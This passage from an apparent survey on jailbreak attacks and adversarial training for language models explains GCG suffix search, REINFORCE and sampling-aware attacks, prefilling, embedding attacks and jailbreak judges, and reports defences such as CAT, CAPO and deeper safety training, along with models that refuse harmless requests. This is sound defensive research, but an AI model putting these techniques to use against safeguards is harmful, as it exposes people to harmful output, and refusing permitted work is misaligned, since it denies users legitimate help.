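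Both similarities come from chrF, an automatic measure that compares short runs of characters. Of the three such measures that Michel and colleagues tried, chrF agreed best with human ratings, but its correlation with them was only 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English. A good translation can still get a low score if it uses different words from the human one.

Preserving meaning matters for training as well as for measurement. Adversarial training pairs each altered sentence with the original translation, just as it pairs an altered picture with the original label. One of the unrestricted attacks changed a French question meaning "Why do this?" into one meaning "building do this?". If the altered question is still paired with the original translation, the model learns from a wrong pair. Michel and colleagues trained French-to-English models entirely on altered sentences. The table gives the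 models' chrF scores out of 100 on clean text and the share of the score they lost under typo attacks.

| Training | Score on clean text | Loss under typo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.67 | 23.60% |
| On unrestricted word replacements | 53.39 | 25.67% |
| On typos | 55.60 | 15.72% |

Training on typos made the model more robust to them with almost no loss on clean text, although the test used the same kind of attack as the training. Training on unrestricted replacements made the model worse on both clean text and typos. Mixing in the original sentences removed most of the loss on clean text but still didn't protect against typos.

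### How judges work

A translation can be compared with a human version, but a set of forbidden answers usually provides no such reference, so each answer has to be judged. Early studies of jailbreaks searched for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help" and counted every answer without one as a successful attack. Later studies used a classifier trained on labelled answers or gave a general language model written instructions for grading.

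Counting everything that isn't a refusal exaggerates how well attacks work. Suppose the crossword assistant replies, "Cheating at a crossword, what fun! Let's begin," and then gives no solution. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a jailbreak, although the reader has learned nothing. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a judge that also considers whether the answer is useful. A language model reads the forbidden request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the judge computes

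$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

The variable "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness has its ratings rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25, and its score is their average, 0.5. The benchmark has 313 forbidden requests, chosen so that a person with internet access can check the facts in an answer.

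Souly and colleagues compared nine judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the search for refusal phrases overestimated success by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. A trained classifier from HarmBench, another public benchmark, did about as well on this measure.

Part of the explanation is that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. Souly and colleagues tested this in two ways that prevented refusals from affecting the result. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and gave them to a model without safety training, which answers such requests even without a jailbreak. They also applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers. A few jailbreaks still produced detailed answers, and an attacker who picked the best one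 for each request would have averaged a score of at least 0.95 on each of the three safety-trained models in the study.

### How often judges are wrong

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the judge flags. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both on 596 answers that people had labelled. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of failures a judge would report for each real one:

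| Judge | Precision | Recall | Failures reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 117 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, with instructions | 0.810 | 0.648 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with instructions | 0.940 | 0.174 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with instructions | 0.889 | 0.059 | 7 |

The same answers would make a model look very vulnerable or almost perfectly safe, depending on the judge. The three judges with instructions are small models, and Gao didn't tune the instructions, so better models or instructions might miss less. But arguments like those in *Seq2Sick* about a few percentage points mean little if the choice of judge can change the result this much.

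Judges may also do worse on attacks and models unlike those their developers tested. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to check four judges on answers from four models and found that the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance. People labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals. The judges would probably be more accurate on a full set of answers, but attackers produce the kind of difficult cases that the study kept.

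The more attempts an attacker makes, the more likely the judge is to raise at least one false alarm. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which tests attacks over several turns of conversation, estimates that its judge flags about 12% of harmless conversations and misses about 15% of real violations. If a judge wrongly flagged 12% of harmless answers and its errors were independent, an attacker who submitted 20 harmless answers would have a 92% chance of at least one false success. Real errors are not independent, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that an attack that keeps the best of many attempts benefited especially from judges' false alarms.

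These errors can carry over into adversarial training. An inner search that maximises a judge's score may find harmless answers that the judge scores as harmful. The outer update then trains the model to avoid harmless text, while harmful answers that the judge misses never enter the training data. Testing the model with the same judge hides both problems. Rando and colleagues give the extreme case of a defence that blocks every answer its judge marks as harmful, which by definition gets a perfect score when that judge evaluates it.

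### Whether simpler goals would help

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on classifiers, and that another decade of work may bring little meaningful progress. Harm has no formal definition, so researchers have no loss function that measures it directly. Instead, they often search for inputs that make a target string more likely, such as an opening that agrees to help. Researchers also have to show that a defence leaves the model useful for an open-ended range of tasks. Companies update their models without notice, so other researchers can't always repeat a test.

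Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis and proposed studying smaller problems with results that are easy to measure. For example, researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use a slur, which is easier to detect than harm in general. They could also report each kind of failure separately. Some benchmarks count copying protected text as a failure even for models whose developers never trained them to avoid it, so a combined score mixes weak defences with different design choices.

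Their most concrete proposal is a model that hides a key, such as "kumquat-41". Developers train the model to reveal the key only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, and attackers try to extract it. A program can check the output for that string without a judge. At least one successful prompt is known to exist, so a failed attack means the search missed it. This restores some of the advantages of a fixed label set, though a simple check would miss a key that the model spelled backwards.

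Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that success on small problems may not carry over to real ones. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes failed when the colours changed. People discovered that rewriting a request in the past tense could jailbreak most leading models of the time, a weakness automated attacks had missed. A hidden key is therefore a good way to compare search methods, but it can't show whether a model will withhold harmful content in every form it can take. Rando and colleagues also favour well-defined problems for scientific work, but they defend less formal studies that expose clear and immediate dangers in real systems.

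## Searching for the worst input when the output is a string

The inner search is much harder for a language model than for an image classifier, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The input consists of tokens, which an attacker can't change slightly. The output is free text, so the search has no single wrong answer to aim for. Some systems have only one of these difficulties, which lets researchers study them separately:

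| | Output is one of a few labels | Output is free text |
|---|---|---|
| Input can change slightly | Image classifiers | Models that read images or speech and write text |
| Input consists of tokens | Text classifiers, such as spam filters | Language models |

### Tokens in, labels out

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual search for images, doesn't work directly on tokens. The gradient may show that the loss would rise if a word moved a little way from "cheap" toward "free", but no word lies in between. The best-known way around this is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a suffix, a short block of tokens, to the end of the prompt and improves it in steps:

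1. Use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would help the attack at each position in the suffix.
2. Draw a few hundred candidates from these suggestions, each with one token replaced.
3. Run the model on every candidate and keep the best one.
4. Repeat from the new suffix.

The third step makes GCG slow, but it is necessary because a gradient describes small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one.

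Text classifiers such as spam filters show how much difficulty tokens cause by themselves. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels. The six tasks included recognising spam and deciding whether a film review was positive. In two of the tasks, adding a suffix could not change the correct label, and for the other four the researchers checked a sample of attacked texts by hand.

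Adversarial training worked well on these classifiers. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples with GCG, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further training brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas robust image classifiers tend to lose several points. So adversarial training can work on token inputs when the labels are fixed.

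At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker needed more computation to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much. This gap narrowed as the models grew, so if the trend continues, the defender might eventually have the advantage with very large models.

The position of the attack also mattered. Howe and colleagues trained the models against attacks that added tokens to the end of the prompt. Large models kept most of their protection when the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the prompt, but no model reliably resisted tokens inserted at the beginning. Training on randomly chosen tokens gave small models only modest protection against GCG, and large models even less. These weaknesses appeared in classifiers with just two labels, so open-ended output can't be the cause.

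Howe and colleagues included one free-text task, in which they attacked chatbots that had refused harmful requests. They needed another language model as the judge. The smallest chatbots failed to refuse many harmful requests even without an attack. They didn't adversarially train any of these chatbots, so the experiment can't show how much harder free text makes adversarial training.

### Images in, text out

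Models with open-ended output are easy to attack when their input isn't discrete. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make chatbots write chosen toxic phrases. They first used ARCA and GBDA, two token searches that predate GCG, each of which could change up to 30 tokens. Neither search succeeded in more than 8% of cases against Vicuna, a chatbot that its developers had trained to avoid toxic text.

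Carlini and colleagues then attacked chatbots that also read images, including some built on Vicuna. They ran PGD on the pixels for up to 500 steps, and it succeeded every time on all four models. Howe and colleagues cite earlier attacks on image captioning and speech recognition, where the input can also be changed slightly and the output is text.

Both of Carlini's experiments had text output, so the difference in success probably comes mostly from the input. The comparison is imperfect because training a chatbot to read images can change it in other ways. The attack also avoided much of the difficulty of open-ended output by aiming for particular words at the start of the answer. It shows that a search can find an image that forces a chosen output, but not that a search can find the image most likely to cause harm of any kind.

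The token searches could have failed because Vicuna was robust to text. To find out whether the searches were to blame, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions, much like the hidden key that Schwinn and colleagues later proposed. GPT-2, for example, almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after certain unusual openings it writes a closing bracket instead. The researchers found such rare outputs by trying huge numbers of prompts, then tested whether the two searches could produce the same outputs.

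ARCA solved 11% of the cases and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved 31% and GBDA 10%. A failed token search was therefore weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better searches would break chatbots through text alone, and GCG soon did.

### The target string as a substitute for harm

Better searches still need something to maximise. Instead of the total probability of all harmful answers, most attacks use the probability of one target string:

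$$\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ p_\theta(y_{\text{target}}\mid x')$$

The target is usually an opening in which the model agrees to help and repeats the request. Its main advantage is that evaluating it takes less computation than evaluating a free answer. All the target's tokens are known in advance, so the model can compute their probabilities in a single run. A free answer of 200 tokens can't be judged until the model has written it, which takes 200 consecutive steps. The target's probability also has a gradient, whereas a free answer doesn't provide one because the software makes a discrete choice of token at each step.

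The substitute can be badly wrong. Suppose prompt A has a million possible harmful answers, each with a probability of 10⁻⁷, and only one of them begins with the target. The chance of a harmful answer is 10%, but the probability of the target is only 10⁻⁷. Prompt B makes the model begin with the target 60% of the time, but 99% of those answers are harmless and all the others are refusals, so the chance of a harmful answer is 0.6%.

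| | Probability of the target | Loss for the target | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.0000001 | 16.1 | 10% |
| Prompt B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6% |

A search for the target picks prompt B by a wide margin. Adversarial training would then use prompt B and leave out prompt A, even though prompt A is about 17 times as likely to cause harm.

Something like prompt B has occurred in practice. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a suffix for Google's Gemma 1.1 that raised the target's probability above 60%, but the model then completed its answer harmlessly. Carlini and colleagues had reported that earlier chatbots kept producing toxic text once they had begun. How reliably a high target probability predicts harmful output therefore depends on the model, and developers can make it a less reliable predictor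 by training the model to recover after a bad opening.

Geisler and colleagues expect developers to concentrate on blocking the standard opening because so many attacks target it. A model could then pass the usual tests but still give harmful answers that begin differently.

### Searching for harm with REINFORCE

Geisler and colleagues replaced the target with the chance of a harmful answer. They used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. Reinforcement learning trains systems by rewarding good results. In an attack, the reward is the judge's harm score, *h(y)*, and the search changes the prompt rather than the model's weights.

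REINFORCE depends on a short piece of algebra. The average harm is a sum over all answers, and the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. So, if *h* depends only on the answer,

$$\nabla_{x'} \sum_y h(y)\,p_\theta(y\mid x') \;=\; \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x')\,h(y)\,\nabla_{x'}\log p_\theta(y\mid x')$$

The right side is an average over answers the model might write, so a search can estimate it from a sample. The judge only needs to score each finished answer and doesn't have to be differentiable.

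With just a few answers, this estimate varies a lot from one sample to the next. Geisler and colleagues reduce the variation by comparing each answer with the others. If the sample contains *K* answers, answer *i* gets the weight

$$w_i = h(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} h(y_j)$$

Suppose a model writes four answers, and the judge scores the one harmful answer 1 and the three harmless answers 0. The harmful answer gets a weight of 1, and each harmless answer gets −1/3. The search then looks for a prompt that makes the harmful answer more likely and the harmless ones less likely.

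If all four answers are harmless, every weight is zero and the search has no direction. This happens most of the time on a well-defended model. When one answer in a thousand is harmful, a sample of four contains a harmful one only about 0.4% of the time. Geisler and colleagues add a small constant to the formula so that the search at least moves away from the harmless answers. They also choose the sample deliberately. It contains:

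- the usual target string;
- a random answer;
- the greedy answer, which the software obtains by always picking the most probable token;
- the most likely harmful answer found so far, if there is one.

The target helps start the search, but the search can switch to another harmful answer that the model is more likely to give. On Llama 3 8B, a chatbot from Meta, GCG with the target string succeeded on 35% of requests. Adding a random answer made almost no difference. Saving harmful answers raised the success rate to 56%, and including the greedy answer brought it to 73%.

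The new objective helped on all five models without special defences. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests on which GCG succeeded:

| Model | Target string | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

Geisler and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The attack's success rate rose from 2% with the target string to 23% with REINFORCE. It reached 50% when the search started from harmful answers that the unprotected model had given, but that figure covers only the requests for which such answers existed.

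These gains may be somewhat inflated because the same judge guided the GCG search and scored the results, though Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a random sample of answers. The improvement on Llama 2 was also much smaller, from 17% to 22%, with a version of PGD adapted to text.

The objective seems to matter more than the gradient. When Geisler and colleagues replaced tokens at random and used REINFORCE only to choose between the candidates, the attack still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. This makes sense because, for discrete inputs, the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacements to try.

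### Sampling more than one answer

Geisler and colleagues scored only the greedy answer to each final prompt. A greedy answer can be a refusal even when 10% of the other answers are harmful, as with prompt A. If many users sent the same prompt, at least one would eventually receive a harmful answer.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) treats repeated sampling as part of the attack. An attacker with a fixed amount of computation can use it to improve the prompt or to sample more answers. Most published attacks use nearly all of it on the prompt, even though one GCG step takes as much computation as generating 92 answers of 256 tokens, and one step of the REINFORCE version takes as much as generating 392.

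Collecting more answers reduced the computation needed for a given level of harm by up to a factor of 100. With the same amount of computation, it raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. Beyer and colleagues used 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the judge from *StrongREJECT* scored at least one answer above 0.5. After 250 steps of GCG with the usual target, the results were:

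| Model | Success with one answer | Success with 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover from bad openings | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when each model gives one answer, but less safe when each gives 50. Some of the increase in measured harm with more answers may come from the judge mistakenly flagging harmless answers.

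If each independent try had a 2% chance of success on every request, 50 tries would break the model with circuit breakers on about 64% of requests. The actual figure was only 11%, so the remaining risk must be concentrated in a small number of requests. The same calculation gives 87% for the model that recovers from bad openings, compared with an actual 52%.

For a single request, if the tries are independent, the prompt with the highest chance of causing harm on one try also has the highest chance of causing it at least once in 50 tries. Adversarial training therefore doesn't need a different objective for persistent attackers, provided that its search estimates the chance of harm correctly. The search needs to look beyond the greedy answer, or it may discard prompts that would be useful for training.

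Beyer and colleagues also found that GCG mostly made the model refuse less often and did little to make the answers it did give more harmful. With several other methods, later prompts were hardly better than the first one, and much of the apparent progress came from having more tries. The REINFORCE version of GCG rewards harm directly but followed the same pattern as ordinary GCG, and they could not explain why.

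They also tested an objective that needs neither a target nor a judge. It favors prompts that make the first token of the answer as unpredictable as possible. Refusals nearly always begin in the same few ways, so spreading the probability over more first tokens makes other kinds of answers more likely. On Llama 3.1 with 50 answers, five steps of this search succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 46% for the usual target. After 250 steps, the figures were 84% and 79%. But with only one answer, the usual target did better, at 37% compared with 29%.

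The same objective reached 55% on the model trained to recover from bad openings. Beyer and colleagues suspect that this model learned to recover only from the agreeable openings in its training data. Against circuit breakers, the objective did worse than the usual target, at 7% compared with 11%, so it supplements that target rather than replacing it.

### Searching among vectors

Sampling makes the objective more accurate, but the input still consists of discrete tokens. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and developers can search over these numbers instead during training. The numbers can change slightly, so PGD works on them almost as it does on pixels.

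The embeddings that such a search finds usually don't correspond to any text. Suppose a model represented each token with only two numbers, with "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0.6, 0.8), about 0.9 apart. A search that may move "cat" by at most 0.1 can reach (0.95, 0.05), which isn't the embedding of any word, but it can't reach "dog". It also can't add a suffix, because it only changes the embeddings of tokens already in the prompt.

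When adversarial training searches over small changes to embeddings, the inputs it covers have little in common with those available to a real attacker. The search includes embeddings that no typed text can produce, and it misses prompts that a user could type. Robustness to small embedding changes therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to text attacks, so researchers have to test whether it carries over.

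Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much more control embeddings give an attacker. He chose a random sequence of output tokens and searched for changes to the first few embeddings that would make a model write exactly that sequence. He placed no limit on the size of the changes. The longest sequence that he could force in half of the attempts grew in proportion to the number of embeddings under his control:

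$$t_{\max} = \kappa\, a$$

Here *a* is the number of embeddings, *t_max* is the number of output tokens and *κ* depends on the model. In Pythia, a family of open language models, *κ* ranged from about 24 for a model with 70 million parameters to 128 for one with 1.4 billion, so changing a single embedding in the larger model could determine about 128 output tokens.

Replacing real tokens gave far less control. Fort tested this only on the 70-million-parameter model, where he had to replace about eight input tokens to control one output token. His search went through the positions once and chose the best token for each, so a better search might need fewer.

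Fort explains the difference by the amount of information the attacker controls. Each embedding in the small model has 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits. An embedding should therefore give the attacker about 525 times as much control as a token. The measured ratio was about 200, which is fairly close for such a simple theory.

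The same reasoning is one explanation for why image classifiers are so easy to fool. A typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 numbers, and choosing one of a thousand labels takes only 10 bits. Forcing a language model to write a long, exact text takes far more bits. But Fort's figures are for exact sequences of random tokens, the hardest kind of target. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer from a chatbot should need much less control.

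### What the faster search costs

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, by Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, uses embedding searches for adversarial training. Its two methods, CAT and CAPO, use the same ten-step search but apply different losses afterwards. The paper compares their compute with that of R2D2, an earlier method from the developers of HarmBench that searches for suffixes with GCG during training. The table counts each run of the model and each gradient computation as one pass.

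| | R2D2, searching over tokens | CAPO, searching over embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for one adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 |
| Passes for the whole training | 165.6 million | 0.55 million |
| Examples in each outer update | 256 | 64 |
| Time for each outer update | 26 minutes | 3.2 seconds |

Finding one example takes about 128 times less compute with embeddings, and the whole training takes about 299 times less. The difference in time per update is even larger, but R2D2 also uses four times as many examples in each update.

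A full search takes too much compute even for R2D2. Its 2,570 passes cover only five GCG steps, with one gradient computation each. The full attack that Geisler and colleagues ran takes 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 runs of the model for a single request. R2D2 partly makes up for its short searches by continuing to improve suffixes from earlier in training.

### Whether the protection carries over to text

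Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models with three attacks that use real text. GCG adds a suffix, AutoDAN evolves prompts from jailbreaks that people wrote, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly. The results for Mistral-7B, an open chatbot, show that the protection carried over unevenly:

| Attack | Success before training | After CAT | After CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
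| GCG | 87.5% | 17.5% | 20% |
| AutoDAN | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 90% | 77.5% | 7.5% |

CAT offered little protection against PAIR on Mistral and none on Phi-3-mini, where PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests both before and after training. CAPO reduced that rate to zero. Both methods used the same kind of search, so the difference must come largely from the rest of the training. Each figure is based on only 40 requests, so a single request changes a result by 2.5 percentage points.

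The embedding search was necessary. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma the same way but without the attacks, it became no more robust. Across a handful of Gemma models, those with a lower loss under embedding attacks also had a lower loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99.

More surprisingly, a single large step worked about as well as ten, although the model lost slightly more of its general ability. Mądry and colleagues had found that training image classifiers with one large step did not protect them against PGD. The two findings may not conflict, because Mądry and colleagues tested their classifiers with a stronger search over the same kind of input they had used in training, while Xhonneux and colleagues tested their chatbots with text.

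A search can also alter the numbers deeper inside the network, after the model has begun to process the prompt. Casper and colleagues developed this approach, called latent adversarial training. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, it sometimes helped models forget hidden triggers that someone had planted in their training data. Changes deep inside the network are even further removed from anything a user could type, so how well training on them stops jailbreaks also has to be tested with real prompts.

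Later tests of CAT and CAPO confirm that much of the protection carries over, but the results vary. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) tested models with direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. On the chatbot Zephyr-7B, the attacks' average success rate was 86% before adversarial training, 7.5% after their own run of CAT and 23% after CAPO.

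On Mistral, Zhang and colleagues measured averages of 10% for CAT and 44% for CAPO. Xhonneux and colleagues had found CAPO far stronger than CAT on the same family of models, mainly because of its results against PAIR, an attack that Zhang and colleagues didn't use. Giving more weight to the examples with the highest loss reduced CAPO's average on Mistral to 21%, without changing the embedding search.

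## Teaching the model what to answer instead

After the inner search finds an input that breaks the model, the outer update changes the weights so that the input no longer breaks it. For a classifier, it's enough to raise the probability of the correct label. If the probability of "cat" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the total probability of the wrong labels falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

A language model spreads its probability over countless answers, many of them acceptable, so developers have to decide which ones to make more likely. Most choose one written refusal, along with one harmful answer to make less likely.

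### The toward-and-away loss

Xhonneux and colleagues trained their CAT models with a loss that the developers of HarmBench had introduced for R2D2. Let *x′* be the attacked prompt, *y_r* the refusal and *y_h* the harmful answer. Let *x_u* and *y_u* be an ordinary request and a good answer to it. For one example of each kind, the loss is

$$L = \underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x')}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_h\mid x')}_{\text{away}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big)}_{\text{utility}}$$

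The toward term falls as the refusal becomes more likely. In CAT, the refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The away term falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. This answer is the target string that the inner search is designed to make more likely. The utility term keeps the model answering ordinary requests.

Suppose that, given an attacked prompt, the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the refusal and 0.1 to the harmful answer. The toward term is 1.6 and the away term is −2.3. If training changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.01, the terms become 0.7 and −4.6, so their sum falls from −0.7 to −3.9.

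The away term has no minimum. Cutting the harmful answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 hardly changes the risk, but it lowers the loss by 4.6, as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.01. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs to the toward and away terms. Their other method, CAPO, measures how much the refusal's probability has risen relative to the harmful answer's since training began. Its loss is smallest when this gain reaches a set value, and rises again beyond it. This keeps the model close to its starting point, so CAPO doesn't need a utility term.

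R2D2's developers found that a model trained without a utility term could end up refusing every prompt. Even with the term, R2D2 often refused harmless requests when Xhonneux and colleagues tested it on 40 of them, such as "Tell me a story", phrased in the same style as the harmful requests used in training. Earlier evaluations had missed the problem because they used the usual chat format for harmful requests but not for utility questions.

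Distributional adversarial training, or DAT, the method of Hu and colleagues, keeps the toward and away terms but trains on a more varied set of prompts. It also replaces the utility term with a measure of how much the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts has changed. This measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* over the same tokens:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

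It is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they become more different. DAT compares the model with its original version, so the model can keep its whole range of ordinary answers instead of copying one good answer to each request.

### What the loss leaves open

The toward term depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in one refusal, and the away term on those it assigns to the tokens in one harmful answer. Neither term specifies how the model should continue a response that begins differently.

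Suppose a jailbreak asks the newspaper's crossword assistant for the answer to 7 across. After training, the assistant opens with its standard refusal 99% of the time and with "Sure, 7 across is" 1% of the time. Two models could share these probabilities and still continue differently:

```
Jailbreak prompt
├── 99%  "Sorry, I can't do that."
└──  1%  "Sure, 7 across is"
          ├── Model A always adds: "one I can't give away."
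          └── Model B always adds: "LANTERN."
```

Suppose also that the harmful answer in the training data starts with different words, and that both models give it the same negligible probability. Their toward terms are both −log 0.99, or about 0.01, and their away terms are equal too. The training loss can't tell the models apart, but their behaviour differs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
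| Harmful answers in normal use | 0% | 1% |
| Harmful answers once the compliant opening is reached | 0% | 100% |

An attacker has several ways to reach that opening. One is to try repeatedly, since over 100 independent tries Model B has about a 63% chance of revealing the solution at least once. A better jailbreak could make the opening more likely. The attacker might also be able to write the first words of the answer and have the model continue (prefilling). Anyone running an open model on their own computer can do this.

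Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They define the recovery probability *r(x′, w)* as the chance that the model explicitly refuses after prompt *x′* and prefix *w*. In Proposition 1, they show that if a prefix can lead to either a refusal or a compliant answer, and the loss doesn't depend on the model's probabilities at or after that prefix, then two models can have the same training loss even though one always recovers from the prefix and the other never does. Their overall refusal rates differ by at most the probability of reaching the prefix, which is 1% in the example. To prove this, they construct two models that are identical except that one always refuses after the prefix and the other always complies.

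Proposition 2 covers prefixes of the harmful answer used in training, where the away term does have an effect. Suppose that answer is "The solution is LANTERN", and training drives the probability of "LANTERN" after "The solution is" to zero. The model could then continue with "not mine to share" or spell the word backwards. The away term's penalty is the same in both cases, because it applies only to the token that came next in the training example.

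Both propositions assume that the probabilities after one prefix can vary independently of those after any other. Real models compute all these probabilities with the same weights, so training on one prefix also changes what happens after others. The propositions therefore prove that the loss doesn't determine whether a model recovers, but they don't prove that a trained model will fail to recover.

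Some evidence suggests that shared weights could help. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took tokens that normally mark the start of a chatbot's reply and inserted them in the middle of harmful answers. The model's internal activity at these tokens distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly the further the answer had gone. So a model can carry information about harm long after its opening words, even if it doesn't use that information to stop.

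*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a reason why training may not use it. A model already tends to finish a refusal it has begun, so the later tokens produce only small gradients. Most of the training signal comes from the first few tokens, and the model learns little about what to do later.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

Measurements on real chatbots fit this explanation. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with the same models before safety training. It measured how much their probabilities differed at each token of harmful answers, and found much larger differences at the first few tokens than later on.

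Beginning answers with a refusal is often enough to make a model look safe. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Training can therefore achieve most of the apparent improvement in safety by making such openings likely.

The protection weakens when an attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. Qi and colleagues prefilled the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version, with the beginning of a harmful answer. The attack succeeded 42.1% of the time with five prefilled tokens and 57.0% of the time with 40.

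Ordinary safety training rarely shows a model how to recover once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't normally start with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning uses answers that the model writes itself, so a model that nearly always opens with a refusal gets little training in recovering from a harmful start.

Qi and colleagues therefore made artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. In half of the cases the refusal came at the start, and in the other half it came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests in this way, along with its own earlier answers to ordinary requests:

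| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the requests from its original paper | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying how the software samples tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training made the model only slightly less useful. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred its answers to an older model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But this is not adversarial training in the full sense, because Qi and colleagues didn't search for new failures as the model improved. GCG also still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests, even after the model had learned to recover from a bad opening.

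The first tokens of an answer also matter when someone retrains a model to remove its protection against harmful requests. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's token probabilities, with the strongest limits on the first five tokens, the rate rose to only 4.6%.

Another approach is to delay the decision to answer or refuse. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) first writes an assessment of the request. Training then changes its probabilities throughout the assessment, most of all around the decision. This removes the dependence on the opening words, although overwriting the decision still changed how safe the reply was.

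### Adversarial Self-Distillation

Qi and colleagues chose the harmful prefixes in advance. Akhondzadeh and colleagues instead train on the prefixes that the model itself produces under attack. Their method, Adversarial Self-Distillation, relies on the fact that a model often refuses the plain version of a request that a jailbreak gets it to answer. "Distillation" means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. Here they are copies of the same model with different prompts. Each round works as follows:

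1. Attack the current model with several methods, about 228,000 attempts in all, and keep up to 16 successful prompts for each request and attack. Leave out requests that the model answers even without an attack.
2. Make a frozen copy of the model to act as the teacher. It receives the plain request *x*, while the student receives the attacked prompt *x′*.
3. Have the student write several answers to the attacked prompt, and keep those that a judge scores as harmful.
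4. At every position in these answers, give both copies the same prefix and compare their probabilities for the next token.
5. Change the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
6. Do the same for ordinary prompts, which both copies receive unchanged. This "benign anchor" discourages changes in everyday behaviour.

The next round starts from the updated student. For an answer of *T* tokens, the loss on the attacked prompt is essentially

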